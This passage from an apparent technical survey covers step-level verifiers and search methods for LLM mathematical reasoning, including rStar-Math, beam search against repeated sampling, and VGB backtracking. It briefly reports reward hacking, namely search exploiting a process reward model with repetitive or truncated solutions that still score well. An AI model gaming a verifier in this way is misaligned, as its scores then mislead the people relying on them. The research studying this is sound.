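| Majority voting | 67.6% | 17.0% | 68.1% | 82.9% |
| Outcome verifier | 70.7% | 14.4% | 64.0% | 67.1% |
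| Math-Shepherd | 74.9% | 21.2% | 70.1% | 79.2% |
| Tree-PLV | 82.8% | 26.8% | 73.0% | 83.3% |

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, both verifiers trained on correct/incorrect labels did worse than a plain vote. He et al. suspect label noise. This is plausible because a guess is right about half the time, so much faulty reasoning gets labeled "correct". But Tree-PLV only matched the vote on this set.

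Tree-PLV's advantage over Math-Shepherd shrank with better generators. On GSM8K, it was 7.9 points with Mistral-7B, but 0.6 and 1.0 points with two generators specialized in mathematics. On MATH, it was 5.6 points with Mistral-7B, but 1.8 and 0.4 points with the specialized generators, and 0.4 points is two problems out of 500.

Tree-PLV and Math-Shepherd also differ in the solutions they were trained on, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs. He et al. come closer in a smaller experiment, in which verifiers trained on preferences beat one trained on correct/incorrect labels for whole solutions. This was true of preferences between whole solutions, steps and single tokens, and preferences between steps worked best.

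When they raised the margin, the verifier improved at first, presumably because this removed unreliable pairs, but accuracy declined at 0.5. They attribute the decline to losing comparisons between similar steps, which the verifier also needs to learn.

### rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier trained on sibling pairs to steer the search. The system, from Microsoft Research Asia, pairs a small generator with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and improves both over four rounds, using 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers.

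The generator writes each step as a sentence together with Python code, and the system discards steps whose code fails to run. Wrong steps can still pass this filter, because code that divides 48 by 3 runs even when the problem calls for a different calculation.

The system values steps by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each pass, or rollout, follows a path through the tree to a final answer, then adds 1 to the running total of every step on the path if the answer is correct and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's value is its total q divided by its number of visits N, so a step with seven correct endings and one wrong one has a value of 6/8, or 0.75. When choosing among siblings, the search follows the one with the highest

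priority = q/N + 2√(ln(visits to the parent step) / N)

The second term raises the priority of steps that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has 16 visits. A step with nine successes in ten visits has priority 0.8 + 1.05 = 1.85. A sibling that failed on its only visit has priority −1 + 3.33 = 2.33, so the search chooses it over the successful step. A second failure would lower its priority to about 1.38.

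These values are rough because the standard setting uses 16 rollouts per problem, with up to eight candidates at each step. With eight candidates, each gets an average of two rollouts at the first step and fewer deeper in the tree. Guan and colleagues argue that such values are too imprecise to use as target scores but can separate good steps from bad ones.

They therefore take the two sibling steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest, requiring the high-valued steps to lead to a correct answer and the low-valued ones to a wrong answer. Matching each high-valued step with each low-valued one gives four pairs, and the high-valued step is preferred in each. Last steps that share a prefix seldom give different answers, so for the last step they compare whole solutions instead. The verifier, called a process preference model, starts as a copy of the generator modified to output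 a score between −1 and 1, and they train it with the Bradley-Terry loss.

From the third round on, this model guides the search that produces the next training data. Each new step starts with the model's score as its total instead of zero, so the search can favour promising steps before any rollout has tested them. Real outcomes then add to that total, and the initial score matters less as visits accumulate.

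The first round used a generator with 236 billion parameters and only eight rollouts per problem, and its values were too unreliable to train a good verifier. Later rounds used the team's own 7-billion-parameter generator. To measure the verifier's progress separately, Guan and colleagues combined each round's verifier with the same first-round generator. AIME is a hard American school competition that had 30 problems in 2024.

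| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, generator fixed | AIME 2024, generator fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 84.1% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 78% | 85.2% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 90% | 87.0% | 43.3% |

On its own, that generator scored 69.6% on MATH and 3.3% on AIME. The largest improvement on MATH came in round 2, when the team doubled the number of rollouts and before the verifier had guided any data collection. The number of solved training problems rose in round 4 partly because the team allowed up to 128 rollouts on problems that remained unsolved after 16.

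Retraining and search together raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, level with OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from retraining the generator on the best solutions in the trees, which raised accuracy to 78.4% without any search. Search with eight complete solutions per problem raised it to 89.4%, and using 64 solutions added the last 0.6 points. On AIME, retraining raised accuracy from 0% to 26.7%, and search with 64 solutions raised it to 53.3%.

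Guan and colleagues conclude that the verifier largely determines how accurate the system can be once the generator is reasonably strong. Three retrained generators, with 1.5, 3.8 and 7 billion parameters, scored between 68.0% and 78.4% on MATH alone and between 85.4% and 89.4% with the same verifier. Accuracy levelled off by 64 solutions on three of the four benchmarks in the scaling test. The paper reports no decline like the one best-of-N showed on GSM8K in 2021, but that decline began at 400 solutions, far more than 64.

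### Pairs against direct estimates

In the same paper, Guan and colleagues directly tested whether pairs make a better verifier than the values themselves. They trained a second step verifier to predict the values, using squared error as the loss, and an outcome verifier for comparison. They paired all three verifiers with the final generator.

| Verifier | Search | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | College Math | GSM8K |
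|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Best-of-N | 82.6% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Trained on step values | Tree search | 88.2% | 46.7% | 62.9% | 57.6% | 94.6% |
| Trained on step pairs | Tree search | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 59.0% | 95.0% |

Training on pairs gave better results on all seven sets in the full comparison, by 1.7 points on average. The differences are small, at six problems out of 500 on MATH and one out of 30 on AIME. The paper gives a single result for each verifier, so we can't tell how much a second training run would have changed it.

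The two verifiers also differed in which steps they were trained on, not just in the form of the label. The value-trained verifier had to fit every step of its training solutions, including those with middling values, while the pairs included only steps with extreme values. Training a verifier on direct values for those same extreme steps would show whether the comparison itself helps or whether most of the benefit comes from leaving out doubtful steps.

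The much larger lead over the outcome verifier isn't evidence that training on pairs helps, because the outcome verifier was also trained on pairs, in its case pairs of complete solutions. The outcome verifier's search also used less computation. The tree search considers 32 candidates at every step and generates about 5,500 tokens for each complete solution on MATH and 15,700 on AIME, so an equal number of solutions doesn't mean equal computation.

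Fadeeva and colleagues found that direct estimates from their forecasting verifier can also guide a search. This evidence suggests that training on sibling pairs brings a modest improvement, and that most of the benefit comes from having a usable forecast for each step.

### What a ranking tolerates and what it loses

The usual argument for pairs is that a ranking tolerates noisy labels, which is true of errors that sibling steps share. If a weaker generator finishes the solutions, the counts of 7, 6 and 1 might become 4, 3 and 0. All three success rates would be too low, but the order would be the same and the two dependable pairs would still pass Tree-PLV's margin.

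Random error, however, grows when one estimated success rate is subtracted from another. With eight completions and a true success rate of 13 in 16, the typical error is about 0.14 in one rate and about 0.20 in the difference between two such rates. The gap between the subtraction step and the reminder step is only 0.125. A pair records only which step won, so keeping this one would give it the same weight as the pair in which the subtraction step beat the mistake. Discarding close pairs protects against this noise.

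rStar-Math discards them by rank, without a minimum gap, which is less safe. Imagine eight equally good steps that each succeed half the time, with two rollouts each. There is an 80% chance that at least one step succeeds twice and at least one fails twice, and the rule could then pair them although they don't differ. Over many thousands of problems such accidents point in no consistent direction and should largely cancel out, but they do waste training data.

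Discarding close pairs also makes the verifier's training task easier than the task it performs during search. It learns to separate the best siblings from the worst, while a search with 32 candidates often requires choosing among several good ones. Li and colleagues raised a similar concern about verifiers of complete answers.

One problem with the lack of an absolute scale is that scores for steps with different prefixes may not be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so sibling pairs alone don't determine whether a step on one branch should outscore a step on another. Tree search mostly avoids this problem because it chooses among siblings as it moves down the tree. Beam search compares all surviving branches at once, so it needs scores that are consistent across branches. The network may achieve this consistency by generalizing, but training on sibling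 pairs doesn't require it.

The other is judging whether the best candidate is good enough. rStar-Math's scores lie between −1 and 1, but they are not an absolute measure of a step's quality. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the preferred step scores 1 and the rejected one −1, whatever their success rates, so training pushes a preferred step that succeeds three times in eight towards the same score as one that succeeds seven times in eight. The system returns its highest-scoring solution either way, but a rule for stopping early or giving up needs a calibrated score, one that matches how often such steps succeed.

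### Using the pairs to retrain the generator

The same kind of pair can train the generator directly, with no verifier left to run at inference time. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each step, let g be the logarithm of how many times likelier the new generator is to write it than the old one. Then

loss = −log σ(β(g(better step) − g(worse step)))

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with βg in place of a verifier's score, where β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better step and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. DPO can make the generator less likely to write a bad step, but it can't reject a step that has already been written, as a trained verifier can.

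*MATRIX* (Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) used this method for an agent that answers questions about images and files by calling tools such as web search and Python. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, first learned to imitate 177,000 automatically checked examples of tool use. Then it proposed several actions at each step and ran all of them, and a language model acting as verifier picked the best one based on the results. Pairing the chosen action with each of the others produced 11,000 preference pairs for DPO.

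This rule sets no minimum margin, so in the pencil problem it would keep the subtraction step over the reminder and train the generator away from a good step. The labels also depend on the language model's judgment instead of a known answer, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers may perform poorly on unfamiliar data.

Accuracy on GTA, a set of 229 realistic tool-use queries, rose from 42.3% to 65.4%, but that gain combines the effects of imitation and preferences. An experiment on another benchmark, Agent-X, measures the two separately. The share of tasks with the correct final result was 25% for the original model, 31% after imitation and 39% after DPO. The agent ran without a verifier in these tests, so the gain reflects better proposals rather than selection among them.

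*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) applies DPO to two levels of reasoning. A planner writes a short description of the next step, an executor writes the step in full, and each learns from its own preference pairs. Xiong et al. chose this approach partly to avoid a separate process reward model, which takes more resources to maintain and can lead to reward hacking. The method still trains a critic to estimate the chance of success, but uses it only to prepare the pairs.

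Xiong and colleagues argue that these estimates only need to rank two candidates correctly. They keep a pair if the logarithms of the two success rates differ by more than 0.4. With plain counts of successes out of 8, this rule drops 7 against 6 (a difference of 0.15) and keeps 6 against 1 (1.79). It also keeps 2 against 1 (0.69), even though that order is no more likely to be right than 7 against 6 (71% for both, under the assumption used earlier). A logarithmic margin therefore admits more doubtful pairs on hard problems, but it also keeps steps that might double a small chance of success, which a fixed margin of 0.375 would discard.

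With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method averaged 66.1% on four sets of mathematics, science and logic questions. The same two-level model averaged 55.3% when it learned from pairs of whole solutions. An ordinary model without a planner averaged 59.1% when trained on step pairs and 51.6% when trained on whole-solution pairs. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone reached 60.0% from the same starting point, so without the planner, step pairs had no advantage over it.

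## Beam search that falls behind repeated sampling

A step verifier lets a system guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang tested whether this guidance keeps its advantage as the number of samples grows. Beam search did much better than plain sampling with one sample, but worse with 32.

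The work began as an ICLR 2025 workshop paper. Yu, Li and Wang (2026) published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The journal version added "Beam" to the title, which narrows it to the kind of search the experiments tested.

### An early lead that disappears

The generators were two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH. The verifiers were an outcome value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will end at the right answer, and a PRM, which scores the steps for correctness.

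Yu, Li and Wang ran a beam search that kept the best b of K candidate continuations at each step until b solutions were complete. They compared the coverage of these solutions with that of b solutions from repeated sampling.

This comparison gives both methods the same number of finished solutions, but beam search uses more computation. It generates K steps for every b it keeps, so it produces roughly K/b times as much text, and running the verifier adds further computation. With equal computation, repeated sampling could draw more solutions and would probably catch up sooner.

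In the February 2025 preprint, PRM-guided search on GSM8K led repeated sampling by over 20 points at one sample but trailed it by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at 4 samples and led by about 20 points at 32.

In 77% to 89% of the value-guided searches that failed, the search had pruned every valid path. The generator had written a beginning that could have led to the answer, but the verifier ranked it too low for the search to keep it.

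Widening the beam may not fix this, because it adds competitors as well as room for lower-ranked candidates. Suppose that, in the pencil problem, the verifier scores "All 48 pencils go to the three friends" above "48 − 15 = 33", the generator writes each of them half the time, and every survivor gets four continuations. A beam with 2 places then has 8 candidates, about 4 of them with the mistake, and a beam with 32 places has 128 candidates, about 64 of them with the mistake. In both cases, candidates with the mistake usually fill every place.

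Repeated sampling does not have this bottleneck. Suppose every question on a benchmark is as hard as the pencil problem, so each attempt has a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that the verifier leads beam search to the right answer on 85% of the questions, but on the other 15% it eliminates every sound path, whatever the beam width.

| Finished solutions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
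| Coverage of repeated sampling | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% | almost 100% |
| Coverage of beam search | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Beam search starts 55 points ahead of repeated sampling and ends 15 points behind, although the verifier is right about most questions. The verifier's errors limit the coverage beam search can reach, while each additional independent sample is another chance to solve a question.

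Widening the beam does help somewhat. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that a beam that keeps w paths loses a sound one only when at least w bad paths outscore it, whereas a search that keeps a single path loses it when just one does. According to its analysis, a wider beam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the verifier can overrate a bad path at every further step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a worst-case example in which the necessary width grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

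Yu, Li and Wang found that verifier failures were worse on harder and out-of-distribution problems. Their PRM was trained on noisy step labels, and they did not test larger verifiers, so beam search might outperform repeated sampling for longer with a better verifier.

### What the user gets back

All of these comparisons use coverage, which is their main limitation. At one sample, coverage and selection accuracy are the same, so the early lead of over 20 points would give users better answers. At 32 samples, repeated sampling's lead improves the returned answer only if a selection method can pick the right solution from the pool.

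Best-of-N results can decline as the number of attempts grows. Stroebl et al. (2026) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the best number of attempts is often under 10 when the checker is imperfect, because the harm from accepting wrong answers outweighs the benefit of further tries.

Snell and colleagues had already found a similar crossover in returned answers in 2024. They used a PaLM 2 generator on 500 MATH problems, with a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels from the same generator. At each step, their beam search kept the best N/M of N candidates and expanded them back to N. A weighted vote then chose among the N finished solutions. Best-of-N used the same kind of vote, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of steering.

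Beam search was well ahead at small budgets. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, the lead shrank and beam search often fell behind.

Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, in which the generator continues up to three steps beyond a candidate step and the PRM scores the end point. It generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget, although looking ahead should improve the choice of step when the PRM is accurate. Part of the reason is that looking three steps ahead counts as four samples, which leaves room for only a quarter as many beams. They attribute the rest to exploitation of the PRM. Some of the solutions that the search found ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others were only one or two steps long.

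They then divided the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, a larger budget made beam search worse but did not hurt best-of-N. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

This looks like the opposite of the result from Yu, Li and Wang, whose searches had more trouble on harder problems. The difference in measures, coverage versus voting, could explain it. If one sample in a hundred reaches the right answer to a hard question, a large pool will probably contain that answer, so the question counts as solved under coverage, but a vote will seldom return it. Beam search can make the right answer more common among the final solutions, which helps the vote even if the search misses some questions altogether. The two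 projects also used different generators and verifiers, so this explanation is a guess.

A system needs less computation if it picks the better method for each level of difficulty. Snell and colleagues did this and nearly matched best-of-N at 64 solutions with a budget of 16. At small budgets, estimating difficulty from the verifier's average scores worked about as well as using known answers. But the estimate took 2,048 samples per problem, which they did not count in the budget.

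### How noise limits the useful width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how wide a beam should be. They treat a verifier's score as true quality plus random noise:

score = μ + ε

Here ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the simplified case, exactly one of n candidates is right, and it is better than the wrong ones by Δ.

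As in best-of-N, the highest score in a large group usually overstates its candidate's quality, here because of lucky noise. Among n − 1 wrong candidates, the average size of this overstatement is approximately

bonus = σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

The single right candidate gets no such bonus, because it is one draw and its noise averages zero. When the bonus exceeds Δ, the best-looking wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. Setting the two equal gives the largest pool that Dalal and colleagues consider useful:

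n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The beam search samples k continuations of each of the k candidates it keeps, so the pool has k² candidates and the largest useful beam width is √n̂, rounded down.

| Quality gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

The useful beam width rises very steeply as verifier noise falls, so Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the verifier before widening the beam. They also note that the limit is conservative, because a beam keeps several candidates and often more than one is right.

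Their stronger claim, that searching beyond n̂ gives worse results than not searching, does not follow from the model. With Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, far above the limit of 2.6, the highest-scoring candidate is right about 26% of the time and a random pick 6% of the time, so selection still helps even though it is unreliable. As with best-of-N, this kind of noise can't make a larger pool harmful when every candidate has the same chance of being right. Accuracy can fall only if some wrong candidates get high scores for a systematic reason.

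The experiments compare two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the generator's own word probabilities. It needs no training, and the search keeps the steps with the lowest perplexity. The other is the Math-Shepherd PRM. Each cell below gives accuracy with one sample, then with a beam of four.

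| Generator | Perplexity | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The PRM improved results for all three generators, although it was trained only on mathematics. Perplexity helped none of them. The declines for Llama and Mistral are consistent with perplexity systematically favoring fluent but wrong steps, but they are uncertain, at about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if the two widths are treated as independent measurements.

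Dalal and colleagues found that when Mistral answered high-school biology questions, the two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the selections by perplexity. In one case, the search dropped a path to the right answer over a difference of 0.009. They suggest checking for such narrow margins before widening a beam, since the check doesn't require known answers. If a small set of questions with answers is available, comparing a beam of two with a single sample is a more direct test.

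With the PRM, all three generators did best at a width of four, the widest tested, so the study doesn't show at what width, if any, a PRM-guided beam starts to get worse. At that width, running one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single GPU. The baseline was a single answer, which takes far less compute than a beam that generates 16 candidates per step. The table therefore shows that the PRM's scores carry useful information, but not whether beam search used them better than best-of-N would have.

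### Steering that only breaks even

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) did make that comparison in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used a stronger generator and a PRM from the same family, both with 7 billion parameters, and averaged the accuracy of several kinds of search over 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, ranked by the last step's score | 72.7% |
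| Beam search, 4 survivors | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Keeping only the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| Coverage of 8 samples | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. Steering did no clear harm here, but the tree searches generated considerably more text without a significant gain. Best-first search did far worse. It always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree and stops at the first complete one, so it compares scores from solutions of very different lengths.

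Cinquin and colleagues had hoped that a more careful search for high-scoring steps would help. Their method samples possible next steps one at a time. If m is the best score so far and f is the score of the next sample, it continues as long as

expected value of max(0, f − m) > c

where c is the cost of a sample. Suppose the best score is 0.80 and a further sample has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 0.95, with no other chance of an improvement. The expected improvement is 0.015. The method stops if c is 0.05 and samples again if c is 0.01. Because it doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance, it estimates one from the samples so far.

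This version reached 70.5% with a fixed cost and 71.4% with a cost that encouraged more sampling early, both significantly below best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 in the plain version, which always keeps only the best next step, did not help either (71.6% and 71.2%). Finding a higher-scoring step helps little if the score is a poor measure of the step's quality.

Cinquin and colleagues measured how well PRM scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets outside the PRM's training data. Best-of-N ranked by the last score uses the PRM only at the end of a solution, where it is most accurate. Their Monte Carlo tree search does the same, because it runs every branch to an answer before scoring it.

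Some of the weaker correlation is unavoidable, although they read it as a flaw in the PRM. The generator can still make a mistake after an early step, so even a perfect forecast made at that point would correlate less with the result than one made at the end. Either way, the search's early decisions rest on weaker evidence, and beam search can't undo them.

### Checking less often

Beam search usually calls the verifier after every step, and a step is often just the text up to the next blank line. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that scores barely change over such short stretches. More than half of the score differences across two steps were below 1% of the full range.

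Their method, VG-Search, makes the interval between checks adjustable. With an interval of g steps, it works as follows:

1. Score all current candidates and keep the best B₁.
2. Let the generator extend each survivor by g − 1 steps without any check.
3. Sample B₂ alternatives for the next step from each survivor, then return to the scoring.

A checking interval of one step gives ordinary beam search, while an interval as long as the whole solution gives something close to best-of-N. For a 12-step solution with four survivors and four alternatives each, checking every step requires 192 generated steps and 192 scores. Checking every third step requires 64 scores and 96 generated steps, because only the survivors continue through the unchecked steps.

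The best interval between verifier checks depended on the generator. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small verifier, checking every third step reached about 88% on MATH with a quarter of the computation that ordinary beam search needed for 87.5%. Llama 3.2 3B, a weaker generator without special math training, did best on MATH with a check after every step.

Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the much harder AIME problems, all three generator-verifier pairs tended to do better with fewer checks at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems need broader exploration, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there. The second explanation would fit the weak out-of-distribution scores that Cinquin and colleagues measured.

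Chen and colleagues then chose an interval for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 separate problems. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Diverse verifier tree search is a variant of beam search that splits the beam into separate subtrees, so that one overrated branch cannot fill the whole beam.

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse tree search | Tuned interval |
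|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% |

The tuned version used between 51% and 59% of beam search's computation. Its accuracy gain is less impressive because diverse tree search came within one point of its accuracy at every budget. The advertised gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from intervals tuned on the test problems. With intervals tuned on separate problems, the largest gain was 3.2 points.

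Guided search can also work with larger blocks of text instead of short steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces, used it to guide DeepSeek models block by block, and chose among the finished answers by weighted vote. This method improved more with added computation than standard methods such as majority voting, so the crossover that Yu, Li and Wang found isn't a fixed property of guided search. The block size, value model and final vote all differ from their setup, and any of these could account for the better result.

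### Choosing survivors at random

Yu, Li and Wang proposed a remedy that leaves the verifier unchanged. The search chooses which candidates to keep at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the b highest-scoring ones.

Random selection can save a sound step that the verifier scores too low, but it can also lose one that the verifier scores correctly. Suppose a search has room for two of four candidate steps, and the verifier gives the only sound step 0.6 and the three mistaken ones 0.8 each. Ordinary selection, which keeps the two highest-scoring steps, always discards the sound one. If the search instead makes two random draws, with each candidate's chance proportional to its score, the sound step has a 20% chance in each draw and survives 36% of the time. Now suppose the verifier correctly gives the sound step 0.9 and the others 0.3. Ordinary selection always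 keeps the sound step, while random selection keeps it only 75% of the time.

In the experiments, random selection improved how well the search chose its survivors, by 11.8% according to the preprint's table of results and 11.2% according to its text. This gain is in selection, not coverage, so we can't infer from it how much of repeated sampling's lead the remedy would recover.

*Rollout Roulette* (2025) builds a search method on the same principle by adapting particle filtering, a statistical technique for tracking many possible states. The method extends each partial solution in a set by one step, scores the results with a PRM, and samples the next set with probabilities that depend on the scores. A high-scoring solution can appear several times in the new set, and a low-scoring one still has some chance of being kept.

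However, this protection depends on how extreme the scores are. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four partial solutions with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have an effective sample size of 3.9, so draws are spread across nearly all of them. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.06. Almost every draw then copies the same solution, and the search behaves as if it kept only the one with the top score.

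*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the performance of particle filtering closely followed this measure, and attributed the early collapse to overconfident PRMs. The paper's modified method monitors the diversity of the set of partial solutions and acts to preserve it. One version also looks ahead before drawing. The versions with and without lookahead both outperformed standard particle filtering at every number of partial solutions tested.

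A system could also try to estimate where the verifier is unreliable and explore more there. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tested this by using models to predict each step's uncertainty and sampling more continuations where it was high. The uncertainty models did well on held-out data similar to their training data. During search with generators trained to follow instructions, the method matched beam search but did not beat it. With generators trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it got steadily worse as computation increased. The paper's explanation is that the search reaches partial solutions unlike the training data, where the uncertainty estimates become as unreliable as the scores they were meant to correct.

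## A search that can go back on the verifier's mistakes

Choosing survivors at random gives an underrated step some chance of staying in a beam, but once every survivor contains a bad step, the search can't remove it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Dhruv Rohatgi, Abhishek Shetty and their co-authors, proposes VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which can remove bad steps because it sometimes deletes the latest step and continues from the one before.

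### How small errors add up

VGB doesn't look for the highest-scoring solution. It tries to draw solutions at random in the right proportions:

target probability of a solution ∝ generator's probability × final score

If acceptable solutions score 1 and all others score 0, we could reach this target by running the generator repeatedly and discarding every unacceptable solution, but this can be very slow. If each step has a one-in-three chance of ruining the solution, getting an acceptable 50-step solution takes about 640 million attempts on average.

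A verifier can make this much faster. The true value of a partial solution is the average final score of the generator's completions from it. Stepwise sampling builds one solution from left to right, choosing each step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the value after that step. With true values, the solutions it samples follow the target distribution exactly.

Learned values are only approximate, and their errors can compound. Suppose a model writes test inputs for a program, one number at a time. Each number is positive or negative with equal probability, and every list is acceptable, so all patterns of signs should be equally common. The verifier is almost right, but it overrates any list whose latest number is positive by 10%. Stepwise sampling then picks a positive number 1.1/2.1 = 52.4% of the time. After two numbers, the tree has four branches:

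| Signs | + + | + − | − + | − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Stepwise sampling | 27.4% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 22.7% |

We can measure the damage by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Numbers in the list | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced probability | 2.4% | 6% | 19% | 55% | 98% |

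Although the verifier is never off by more than 10%, almost all long lists end up with too many positive numbers, an effect called error amplification. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that in a very similar example, with a relative error of ε and H steps, the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum. Beam search does even worse on the invented lists because it keeps only positive numbers once its beam is full.

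In the paper's other example, the verifier's score is also accurate but one step late, reflecting every step except the latest one. This score can't help choose the next step, so stepwise sampling does no better than the generator alone. But a search that can go back can use it to tell whether the previous step was a mistake.

### The walk

VGB treats partial solutions as the nodes of a tree and moves between them at random. Write v(s) for the verifier's score of the current partial solution s, and p(a | s) for the generator's probability of adding step a. The possible moves have these weights:

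- delete the latest step: v(s)
- add step a: p(a | s) × v(s with a added)

The probability of each move is its weight divided by the total weight. In the version the researchers analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.

The rule compares a partial solution's own score with the average score of its continuations. If the scores are true values, the two are always equal, so the walk goes forward or back with equal probability. If the verifier has overrated the current position, going back becomes more likely. In the list example, the chance of deleting the latest number is 51.2% if it is positive and 48.8% if it is negative, which offsets the bias towards adding positive numbers.

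The more the verifier overrates a step, the more likely the walk is to go back. Suppose the walk has reached "All 48 pencils go to the three friends", which the verifier overrates at 0.6. From there, the generator writes "48 ÷ 3 = 16" nine times in ten, and the verifier scores that finished solution 0.05. One time in ten, the generator writes a solution that accounts for the school, which scores 0.9. The forward weights add up to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the walk goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.135), or 82%.

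The walk also visits finished solutions in the right proportions. In the long run, it crosses the link between a partial solution and its extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the generator's probability of writing the extended version times that version's score. A finished solution has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its probability times its final score. Wrong scores for partial solutions change how long the walk takes, but not these proportions.

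Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced the original form of this walk in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to constraint problems, such as assignments that satisfy a logical formula, using only rough counts of how many solutions each partial assignment could lead to. Earlier methods built a solution piece by piece from such counts and amplified the errors in them. Sinclair and Jerrum's walk avoided this because it could also remove pieces. VGB replaces the counts with verifier scores and allows a generator that prefers some solutions to others.

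### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem assumes that finished solutions get exact scores and that every other score is within a constant factor of the true value v*:

1/(1 + ε) ≤ v(s)/v*(s) ≤ 1 + ε

With ε = 1, for example, a score may be anywhere from half to twice the true value. After on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves, ignoring further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished solution with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, the solution's distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target. The error therefore no longer grows with the solution's length, and more moves make it as small as we like.

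This search takes many more moves than stepwise sampling. A single walk usually ends on an unfinished solution, so the system must repeat it about H times, where H is the number of steps in a solution, and the total number of moves grows as H³. Making the walk spend more time on finished solutions reduces this to H². For a solution of 100 steps, H² is 10,000, while stepwise sampling takes 100 steps.

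The assumption also requires the verifier to give a score of exactly zero to any partial solution that has no chance of success, because its true value is zero. A learned verifier will usually give such a solution at least a small positive score, and then no finite ε satisfies the bound.

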